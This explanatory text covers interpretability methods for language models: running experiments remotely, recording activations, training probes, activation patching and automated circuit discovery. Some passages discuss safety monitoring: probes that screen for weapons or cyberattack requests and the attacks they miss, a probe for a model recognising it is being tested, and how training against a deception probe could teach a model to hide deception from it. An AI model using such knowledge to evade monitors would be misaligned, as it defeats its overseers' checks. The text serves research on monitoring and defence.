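Researchers without two servers of GPUs can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large open models and lets outsiders record and change the models' activations. Northeastern University develops it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois.

A researcher writes the experiment in NNsight on a laptop and sets it to run remotely. NNsight turns the code into a graph and sends it to NDIF as a text file. A router passes the file to the first of the GPU groups that hold the chosen model, and that group sends copies to the others. Each group runs the experiment on its own slice of the weights. The first group then collects the results, and the laptop downloads only the values the researcher marked for saving.

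This saves time because the model is already in memory, and many researchers can share one copy. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, sending the request added a roughly constant delay, and for models of 3 billion parameters or more, NDIF was faster than running the experiment on a researcher's own allocated machine. Large downloads are still slow. At the 60 MB per second used in one of those tests, the 21.5 GB of stream values in the table above would take six minutes to download, while a single score computed on the server would arrive almost immediately.

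The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for NDIF through a research award, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has supported several of its developers. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes free access to H200 and A40 GPUs on NCSA's Delta system. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* mentions the related DeltaAI cluster and resources from a national programme that gives researchers computing time. People who don't want to write code can use a web application, Workbench.

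NDIF is open only to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, although anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. It serves only the models its staff have chosen to load, which include no closed models such as Claude, and users can't permanently change a model's weights. The pilot included Llama 3.1 405B, but NDIF's description doesn't list its current models, so researchers should check that theirs is running before planning a study around it.

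### Common faults

Most mistakes at this stage produce no error message. The program still saves arrays of the right shape, so the researcher discovers the mistake much later or never.

Researchers can record the wrong layer because tools number layers differently. Lieberum and colleagues number Gemma Scope's layers from zero, so their layer 20 is the output of the 21st block. The list of states that Hugging Face's library returns starts with the embeddings, so item 20 is the input to that block. An autoencoder trained on the block's output will reconstruct the block's input less accurately. A probe may work almost as well, because neighbouring layers are similar, and the researcher then attributes the result to the wrong layer. The position within the layer also matters, because Gemma Scope's attention activations are taken before the heads' final matrix and its MLP activations after a rescaling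 step. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted the weights on loading, which changed the activations but not the predictions. Version 3.0 does this only if the user requests it. A probe trained with one version may therefore fail with the other, even at the same layer.

Padding can cause a researcher to record activations from the wrong token position. Programs add padding tokens to shorter texts so that they can process texts of different lengths together. If the padding comes at the end, the last position holds a padding token in every text except the longest. A researcher can recognise this error when results change with the batch size and become normal when each text runs alone. The special token at the start of a text can also dominate an average, because its activations can be far larger than any other token's. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that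 both Gemma Scope releases leave out start, end and padding tokens, and that Qwen Scope, a similar collection, removes unusually large activations without specifying the cut-off. Applying these dictionaries to every token will produce very poor reconstructions at a few positions.

**Reduced precision.** Lieberum and colleagues compared 4-byte numbers with bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, and found almost no difference in how well the model predicted text with an autoencoder inserted. But they averaged over many texts, and rounding can still hide small effects on a single prompt. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so an intervention that changes a logit of 20 by 0.03 may seem to do nothing. Researchers can spot this when many effects are exactly zero or come in equal steps. Another 2-byte format, float16, can't hold numbers above 65,504, so a very large activation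 becomes infinity and corrupts the calculations that follow. Compressing the weights to one byte or less each changes the model slightly, so it makes sense to compare its predictions with the original's on a small sample first.

Chat-tuned models are trained on text in a chat template, which puts special markers around each user's message and before the reply. If researchers leave the template out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, or answer a request that it would normally refuse. The recorded activations then come from a situation that real users never create. Researchers can catch this mistake by generating a reply and reading it. They should also print the tokens to check for a duplicate start marker, because the template and the tokenizer (the program that splits the text into tokens) sometimes each add one.

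A quick test catches many errors in the recording code. Researchers record an activation, then run the model again with that activation put back in the same place. If the output changes by more than rounding error, the hook is reading from one place and writing to another, or something else in the run has changed.

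## Training probes on activations

Probes usually take less computing than other ways of finding out what information a model's recorded activations contain. The most common kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. AI companies also run probes on live products to catch dangerous requests, which takes little extra computing because the model computes the activations anyway.

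### From labelled texts to a tested probe

Researchers begin with texts labelled 1 if they have a certain property and 0 if they don't. In one task from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the texts are athletes' names and the property is playing basketball. "Jimmy Butler" gets a 1 and "Steve Balboni", a baseball player, gets a 0.

The next step is to choose a layer and a token position. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because ordinary probes did best there. They recorded the activation at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole text. Each text then gives one vector *x*, which the probe turns into a probability:

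$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

There are two common ways to find the weights *w*. Logistic regression adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the average loss over the training texts, where a text's loss is −ln *p* if its label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) if its label is 0. The other method, difference of means, sets *w* to the difference between the two classes' average activations. It needs no optimization, but it ignores how much each number in the activations varies within a class.

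Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The names of two basketball players produce (3, 1) and (5, 1), with a mean of (4, 1), and the names of two baseball players produce (1, 2) and (1, 4), with a mean of (1, 3). The difference between the means is *w* = (3, −2), and setting *b* to −3.5 puts the boundary halfway between them. A new name with activation (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 − 3.5 = 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the athlete as a basketball player. The loss is 0.20 if the classification is right and 1.70 if it is wrong. Logistic regression would use the losses on the four training names to improve *w* and *b*.

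Activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the training texts. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 1,000 texts, logistic regression can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe on texts it hasn't seen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removed duplicates, including test texts that also appeared in the training set. It also chose features again for each validation split of the training data, so that the validation texts couldn't influence the choice.

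A control task shows how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Researchers assign each word an arbitrary label, the same everywhere the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The labels are unrelated to what the model learned, so a probe can succeed only by learning which word got which label. A score of 97% on the real property is weak evidence that the model represents it if the control score is 90%, but much stronger evidence if the control score is 55%.

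Kantamneni and colleagues measured their probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the property it is meant to detect than to a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Where the compute goes

Nearly all the computation goes into recording the activations. For 100,000 texts of 500 tokens each, the model processes 50 million tokens. The calculation below uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the GPU speed and prices assumed earlier.

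| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| GPU time | 0.56 GPU-hours | 4.9 GPU-hours |
| Price at $2.50 per GPU-hour | $1.40 | $12 |
| Storage for one token per text, one layer | 0.8 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Storage for every token, one layer | 410 GB | 820 GB |

The larger model needs two H200s, so its run would take about two and a half hours. Loading the weights and padding shorter texts add to both figures.

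Fitting a probe takes roughly 4 FLOP per weight for each text on each pass through the data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained their probes for 1,000 passes. That many passes over the smaller model's activations would take 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP, about 1/500,000 of the compute needed to record them. A laptop can do this in minutes, so researchers who already have the activations can try many layers and settings.

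Training a probe gets expensive when it has to read every token of very long texts. At a width of 4,096, one layer's activations for a million-token text take up 8 GB. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on texts of this length, the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as on short texts.

Labeling the texts can easily cost more than the computing. At ten seconds per text, a person would take about 280 hours to label 100,000 texts.

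### Sparse autoencoder features against ordinary probes

Many features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) correspond to recognizable concepts. If one of them represents basketball, a probe for basketball might need only that feature instead of thousands of raw activation values. This should help most when labelled texts are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

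For each task, the researchers took the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression. They chose the method with the best validation score for each task before looking at its test score, so that test results could not influence the choice. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

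With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two texts, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the texts, or flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

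Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced. On 60 of the tasks, when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation across the text, they beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes also used every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probes the whole text while limiting the ordinary probes to one token.

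The comparison covers only properties that researchers can already label, so it doesn't rule out using SAEs to discover properties nobody thought to look for. The SAEs date from 2024, but newer dictionaries haven't clearly changed the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the 113 tasks with eight transcoders and found that the models' own neurons did as well as the transcoders or better every time.

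### Probes in deployed systems

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes at Anthropic in 2025 as a cheaper way to detect requests about biological weapons than passing every request to a second language model. They trained the probes on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them harmful. The best probes performed better than a separate classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the main model, but worse than one that cost 9% as much. The red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) whose prompts they used in testing had been trying to beat other defences, so the probes might do worse against someone attacking them directly.

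In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a probe into a full system for screening exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe uses the activations from every layer as the model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks it.

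Training this probe was harder than training the one in the basketball example because each label applies to a whole conversation, and a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger the probe. They also made the loss depend mostly on the positions with the highest scores, so that the probe could give a harmless opening a low score without penalty. Both changes, and using all the layers instead of a few, made the probe better at catching attacks.

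The probe uses almost no compute. By the researchers' estimate, reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes 8 billion. Nearly all the added compute therefore comes from the second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to that classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the total at roughly 1% extra compute for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the company's first version.

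The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, which would include any real attacks, although Anthropic presents it as the rate of refusals of harmless queries. Nobody knows how many attacks the system missed. The best evidence on misses comes from about 198,000 attempts by red-teamers, who found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

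Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they measured the error rates below on test sets, so rates on live traffic may differ. The simple probe averages its scores over the whole text. The selected probe averages them over each run of ten neighbouring tokens, with more weight on the most relevant ones, and uses the highest average. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, on the same task.

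| Errors in tests by Kramár and colleagues | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
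| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe misses nearly every long attack because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If 200 harmful tokens score +5 each and the other 900,000 score −1, the average is about −1. Using the score of the highest-scoring short stretch solves this, but a long text has more stretches that might score highly by chance. One simple probe that used a running average missed only 1.73% of long attacks but wrongly flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts.

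Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language-model classifiers. They also tried sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

A second stage also matters because attacks are rare. If 100 of every million prompts are attacks, the selected probe, at its error rates on short prompts, would catch about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts. Blocking everything it flags would annoy thousands of people, but a second classifier can check the flagged prompts with little compute.

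Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. In the Gemini tests, however, the selected probe missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash did. The two companies tested different kinds of request, so the results don't show which is right in general.

### The evaluation-awareness probe in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a probe for whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. The researchers generated pairs of prompts about the same situation, one of which explicitly called it a test, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts.

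Anthropic calls the probe "somewhat noisy" and found that its results correlated only weakly with those of a second method, the activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic also relied mainly on the verbalizer to estimate, in the system card, that Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns in automated tests, mostly without mentioning it. This estimate is uncertain because the verbalizer can invent details.

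Anthropic has more confidence in cases that both methods flagged, and describes four of them. In one, the model plays an assistant at a fictional credit union and responds to hints that a customer may be suicidal by offering details of crisis lines. It never mentions a test, but the probe's score was among the top 5% and the verbalizer described a safety test. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a probe that flagged 5% of turns and a verbalizer that flagged 7.6% would both flag about four turns in every thousand even if the two methods were unrelated.

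The choice of prompts may explain some of the noise. Half of them included an explicit statement that the situation was a test, so the probe may partly detect mentions of testing. A model might represent being tested differently when the only evidence is an implausible scenario.

### When a good score misleads

A probe can learn a cue that happens to go with the label in the training texts. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, a single SAE feature reached an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. They were recording activations at the last token, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They found the same problem in an ordinary probe, which scored punctuation highest when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Researchers can also check for such cues by training a classifier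 on obvious ones alone, such as length and final character, and comparing its performance with the probe's.

Some side cues are harder to separate from the property the probe is meant to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained on texts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the answer the task calls for, so the probe may have learned to detect either one. To check, researchers can include texts where the two differ. For example, if a prompt tells the model to give a false answer to "Is Paris in France?", the true answer is yes and the required answer is no.

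A unit can have a high AUC without representing the property. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases and got an average AUC of 0.988 over 1,500 phrases. But the web text that activated each chosen neuron most almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases.

Probes can also fail on new kinds of text, as the averaging probe did on long prompts. In another of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, an SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in their French translations. Testing on held-out texts won't reveal this kind of failure if they come from the same source as the training texts. Kramár and colleagues therefore used only test sets that differed in kind from the training data. For example, they trained on user traffic from one Google product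 and tested on traffic from another.

None of these tests shows that the model uses the information. Showing this requires steering the model along the probe's direction, as was done with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran similar experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview, using vectors also made from contrasting prompts. Suppressing these vectors moderately increased misbehaviour.

### Training a model against a probe

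If developers penalize a model during training whenever a deception probe gives a high score, the model might become less deceptive, or its activations might change so that the same deception gets a lower score. In the basketball example, the weights are (3, −2), so moving an activation along the direction (2, 3) leaves the score unchanged because 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0. A model could represent the property along that direction instead, and the old probe would miss it. When an activation has 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions have no effect on a linear probe's score.

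A lower score after such training is therefore poor evidence that the model has improved. Developers can train a new probe on the new activations and test the model's behaviour separately. They can also keep the monitoring out of the training signal. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to find worrying episodes and sometimes fixed the training problems those episodes revealed, but it never used the features' activations as a direct training signal. Fixing problems this way still puts some pressure on the model to avoid detection, though probably much less than penalising every high score would.

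Probes can stop working even when nobody trains against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which a probe failed after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiable results. The model's representations might have changed. But a probe that had learned to detect the required answer rather than the truth would also fail once the model started giving false answers because they were rewarded, even if the model's representation of the truth stayed the same.

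## Finding the components that cause a behaviour

Probes don't show which attention heads and MLPs affect a model's answer, so researchers test this by changing a component's activation while the model runs. They can remove its contribution (ablation), replace it with the same component's activation from another text (activation patching), or add a vector to it (steering). Nothing else differs from an ordinary run, so any difference in the output comes from the change.

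### Ablation and steering

The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual value. If a head adds a number that varies between 9 and 11, the variation carries the information, but later layers have adapted to the average of 10. Setting the number to zero removes both, while mean ablation sets it to 10 and removes only the variation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy when they studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is.

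In steering, researchers add a vector *v* to an activation *x*, scaled by a strength α:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

In the basketball example, *v* can be the probe's weights, (3, −2). Adding it once to the average baseball activation, (1, 3), gives the basketball average, (4, 1). If the model then writes that a baseball player played basketball, the direction affects its answer. Researchers can also erase a direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. For the activation (3, 2), subtracting that part leaves about (1.85, 2.77), and the probe's weighted sum falls from 5 to 0.

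Weak steering may do nothing, and very strong steering makes the model write nonsense, so researchers test several strengths. They should also steer with random vectors of the same length. If those change the answer as often as the original vector does, the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in general. Even a successful experiment, like the one that suppressed test recognition in Sonnet 4.5, doesn't identify the components that write the vector or read it.

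### One pair of prompts

A patching experiment needs two prompts that differ only in the thing under study and have the same number of tokens. For GPT-2's task, the clean prompt can be the sentence above, which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", changes one word and should continue with "John".

The usual measure is the logit difference *D*, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as a head that only detects that a name should come next. It also shows changes that barely affect the probabilities when the model is already almost certain.

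Suppose *D* is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The researchers save all the activations from the clean run. They then run the corrupted prompt again, but give one head at the last position the output it had in the clean run. If *D* rises to 1, the recovered effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = 0.6$$

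A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Negative values and values above 1 are also possible. With many pairs, averaging the top and bottom of the fraction separately is safer, because otherwise a single pair with nearly equal clean and corrupted scores can dominate the result.

It helps to patch the residual stream first, then individual heads. Before the first block, the two runs differ only at the changed name, so patching that position must give a recovery of 1. After the last block, patching the final position also gives a recovery of 1. The layers where the effect moves from the name's position to the final position show where heads carry the information across.

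Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the name on its own, restoring one in the corrupted run recovers the correct answer, but corrupting one in the clean run has no effect. If the model needs both heads, restoring one has little effect, while corrupting one makes the answer wrong.

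The choice of corrupted prompt partly determines what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the corrupted prompt contains a random new name, the experiment tests how the model prefers Mary to a random name. The model could do that without working out who received the drink.

### What it costs to test everything

Each patch needs its own forward pass. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and with 20 token positions and 100 prompt pairs, patching them all takes

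$$1{,}024 \times 20 \times 100 = 2{,}048{,}000 \text{ forward passes}$$

The prompts are short, so the passes process only 41 million tokens. This takes about 27 minutes on an 8-billion-parameter model at the GPU speed assumed earlier, if batches are large enough to keep the GPU busy. The amount of computation becomes prohibitive for smaller components and longer prompts. A prompt 50 times as long has 50 times as many positions to patch, and each pass takes 50 times as much computation.

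| What researchers patch, 100 pairs | Passes at 20 tokens | GPU time at 20 tokens | GPU time at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at each layer | 64,000 | 51 seconds | 36 hours |
| Attention heads | 2 million | 27 minutes | 1,140 hours |
| MLP neurons | 1 billion | 233 hours | 580,000 hours |
| All of these, estimated by attribution patching | 300 | 0.24 seconds | 12 seconds |

### Estimating the effects from gradients

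Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Let *a* be a component's activation in the run that researchers want to patch, *a* + δ its activation in the other run, and *M* the measure, such as the logit difference. The estimate assumes that *M* changes in a straight line:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \delta \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes, one on each prompt in a pair, give δ, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component at every position. The method therefore takes three passes per pair, or 300 for 100 pairs, almost 7,000 times fewer than exact patching of the heads requires.

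In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used it to rank components, then patched the highest-ranked ones to measure their effects exactly. Checking 50 candidates on 100 pairs takes another 5,000 forward passes. These checks show which components were ranked too high, but they can't find an important component ranked near the bottom. The researchers found two main causes of such misses.

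One failure occurs when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and its score for "Mary" is 6 higher than its score for the other position. Softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.998. In the corrupted run, the score for "Mary" is 2 lower than the other score, and its weight is 0.12. The true change in weight is −0.88. The estimate multiplies the change in the score difference, −8, by the slope of the softmax curve at 6, which is only about 0.0025. The result is −0.02, so the head appears to have almost no effect.

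The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component may raise the correct logit directly by 1.00 and lower it through later layers by 0.90, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the 0.90 reduction is 10% too large, the estimated total effect is 0.01.

Their improved method, AtP*, corrects both problems. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps, which adds less than two forward passes per pair of prompts. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. With 32 layers and 100 pairs, this adds 3,200 backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. The second correction helps less when researchers average over many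 prompts, because the exact cancellations differ from prompt to prompt.

Integrated gradients are another remedy. Researchers compute the gradient at several points between the two runs and average the results. In the attention example, five evenly spaced points between 6 and −2 give an estimate of −0.89, close to the true value of −0.88. If researchers get the intermediate points by blending the two input embeddings, five points take about five times as many passes as plain attribution patching. The number of passes also grows with the number of layers if they instead blend the activations layer by layer.

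Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors by comparing estimates with exact patching for the five components that mattered most in each task. They expressed the average error as a share of the range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 20% for the task with Mary and John and 53% for recalling facts. They traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch, and added a correction term for the curvature of that response. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error to 3.5% for the task with Mary and John, but only to 49% for recalling facts. On one task with Pythia-410M, applying it in a single step raised the error from 22% to 47%.

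The correction also needs two backward passes for every head and prompt, whereas an exact patch needs one forward pass, so researchers with a shortlist of heads may as well use exact patching. Zhang and Wang report that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task at this size, but their figure is for a version that treats each head separately. Scoring all components together takes far less compute.

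### Two circuits found largely by hand

Before automated methods existed, researchers found circuits by repeating such experiments and interpreting the results themselves. Wang and colleagues started at the output of GPT-2 small and looked for the heads that directly affect the logits. They used path patching, which changes a component's contribution to one chosen destination and leaves its other connections unchanged. After finding the heads that write the name, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back to the input.

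They explained how the model does the task in terms of 26 of its 144 heads. Some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence and stop the final group, the name movers, from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it. To test the copying, the researchers multiplied the activations for various names by the name movers' weights. The input name was among the five most favoured tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

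When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit except the MLPs with averages, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But they didn't explain what the MLPs do, and left them intact throughout. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The worst group produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the model has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

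The work needed little computation, and most of the effort was human. Five researchers designed separate experiments for each kind of head and still skipped some checks for lack of time.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times as large. The researchers studied how Chinchilla turns a correct answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. They needed a big model because the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, when it had to give the letter.

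Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. The logits are a sum of these components' contributions, so the researchers could calculate each component's direct effect without rerunning the model for each one. Forty-five components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect, and patching them all together recovered most of the model's accuracy on the chosen questions. The researchers examined the attention patterns of the 32 heads among them and sorted the heads into four rough groups. The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it.

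The researchers spent much of the study on what these heads represent. They could compress the heads' queries and keys from 128 dimensions to three without hurting performance on questions labelled A to D, and they suspected that these three dimensions encoded a letter's place in the list. When they replaced the labels with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Patching worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, but a simple description of the heads was only partly correct.

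### Automated circuit discovery

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search, working backwards from the output. It tests a circuit's edges, which are the connections between components. Each edge can be tested separately because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, and a program can change one term in that sum for a single component. ACDC removes an edge, runs the model, and leaves the edge out permanently if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small on the order of 10,000, so testing each on 100 pairs takes about a million passes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this becomes prohibitively slow for large networks.

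Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all edges together. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

$$(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}$$

Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the scores explained only about 27% of the variation in true effects on one programming task, yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. Selection depends only on how the edges rank, so EAP can pick out the important ones even when it misestimates the size of their effects.

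One variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over points between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that another, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer and needs only one backward pass. Edge pruning instead trains a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, with a penalty for every edge that stays switched on. In GPT-2, it found circuits that were as faithful as those from ACDC or EAP but had less than half as many edges. It has also worked on a 13-billion-parameter model.

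### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares such methods on the same models and tasks. Besides the sentences about Mary and John, it includes arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one of them from ARC, a collection of school science questions. Mueller and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness by giving every edge outside it the value from a corrupted prompt:

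$$f = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{empty}}}{D_{\text{model}} - D_{\text{empty}}}$$

The empty circuit has every component corrupted. A circuit with *f* = 1 has the same logit difference as the full model. Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. Its score is the average distance between *f* and 1 over all sizes, so lower scores are better.

| Average distance from the full model | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC easy, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
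|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

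EAP-IG with blended inputs did best overall and needs less computing than the other version, so it is a sensible default. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow, and it tests edges one at a time, which doesn't always predict the effect of removing many at once. Whole components scored poorly, partly because including one brings in all its outgoing edges.

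The scores can hide poor performance on small circuits. The average gives equal weight to each percentage point of circuit size, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges contribute at most about 0.01 if their faithfulness is between 0 and 1. A method could score 0.01 even if all its circuits of that size had a faithfulness of 0. For researchers who want a circuit small enough to read, faithfulness at that size is more useful than the average.

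*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition using MIB. One team averaged the scores from several methods. Another repeatedly sampled the prompts and dropped edges whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Both improved some results, but usually by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the measure above. The second team's approach scored 0.45 on one multiple-choice task, where plain EAP had scored 0.09. There was no clear winner, and the organisers didn't compare running times.

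MIB also tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result. To add 17 and 25, for example, a person carries a one. Researchers pick out directions in the residual stream that might represent the carry, and replace the values along those directions with the values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they have found the right directions, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. On Llama-3.1 8B, directions trained for this purpose produced the expected answer 54% of the time on average across layers, and 65% at the best layer. Replacing the whole stream produced it 35% of the time on average, and 45% at the best layer. Arad and colleagues warn that more flexible methods, which can learn curved patterns, might construct a variable that the model doesn't have, much as a probe can memorize its labels.

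### When an intervention misleads

Other components may take over after an ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which normally do something else or do less, had begun to copy the name. Judging by the final output alone would therefore greatly understate how much the name movers matter. The researchers suspect that the other heads take over because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

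Researchers can look for backups by comparing a component's direct contribution to the logits with the total effect of removing it. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the difference. A large gap is a reason to remove the component and repeat the search. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way. Researchers can also remove suspected groups together, but they can't test every group, because even 26 heads form about 67 million combinations.

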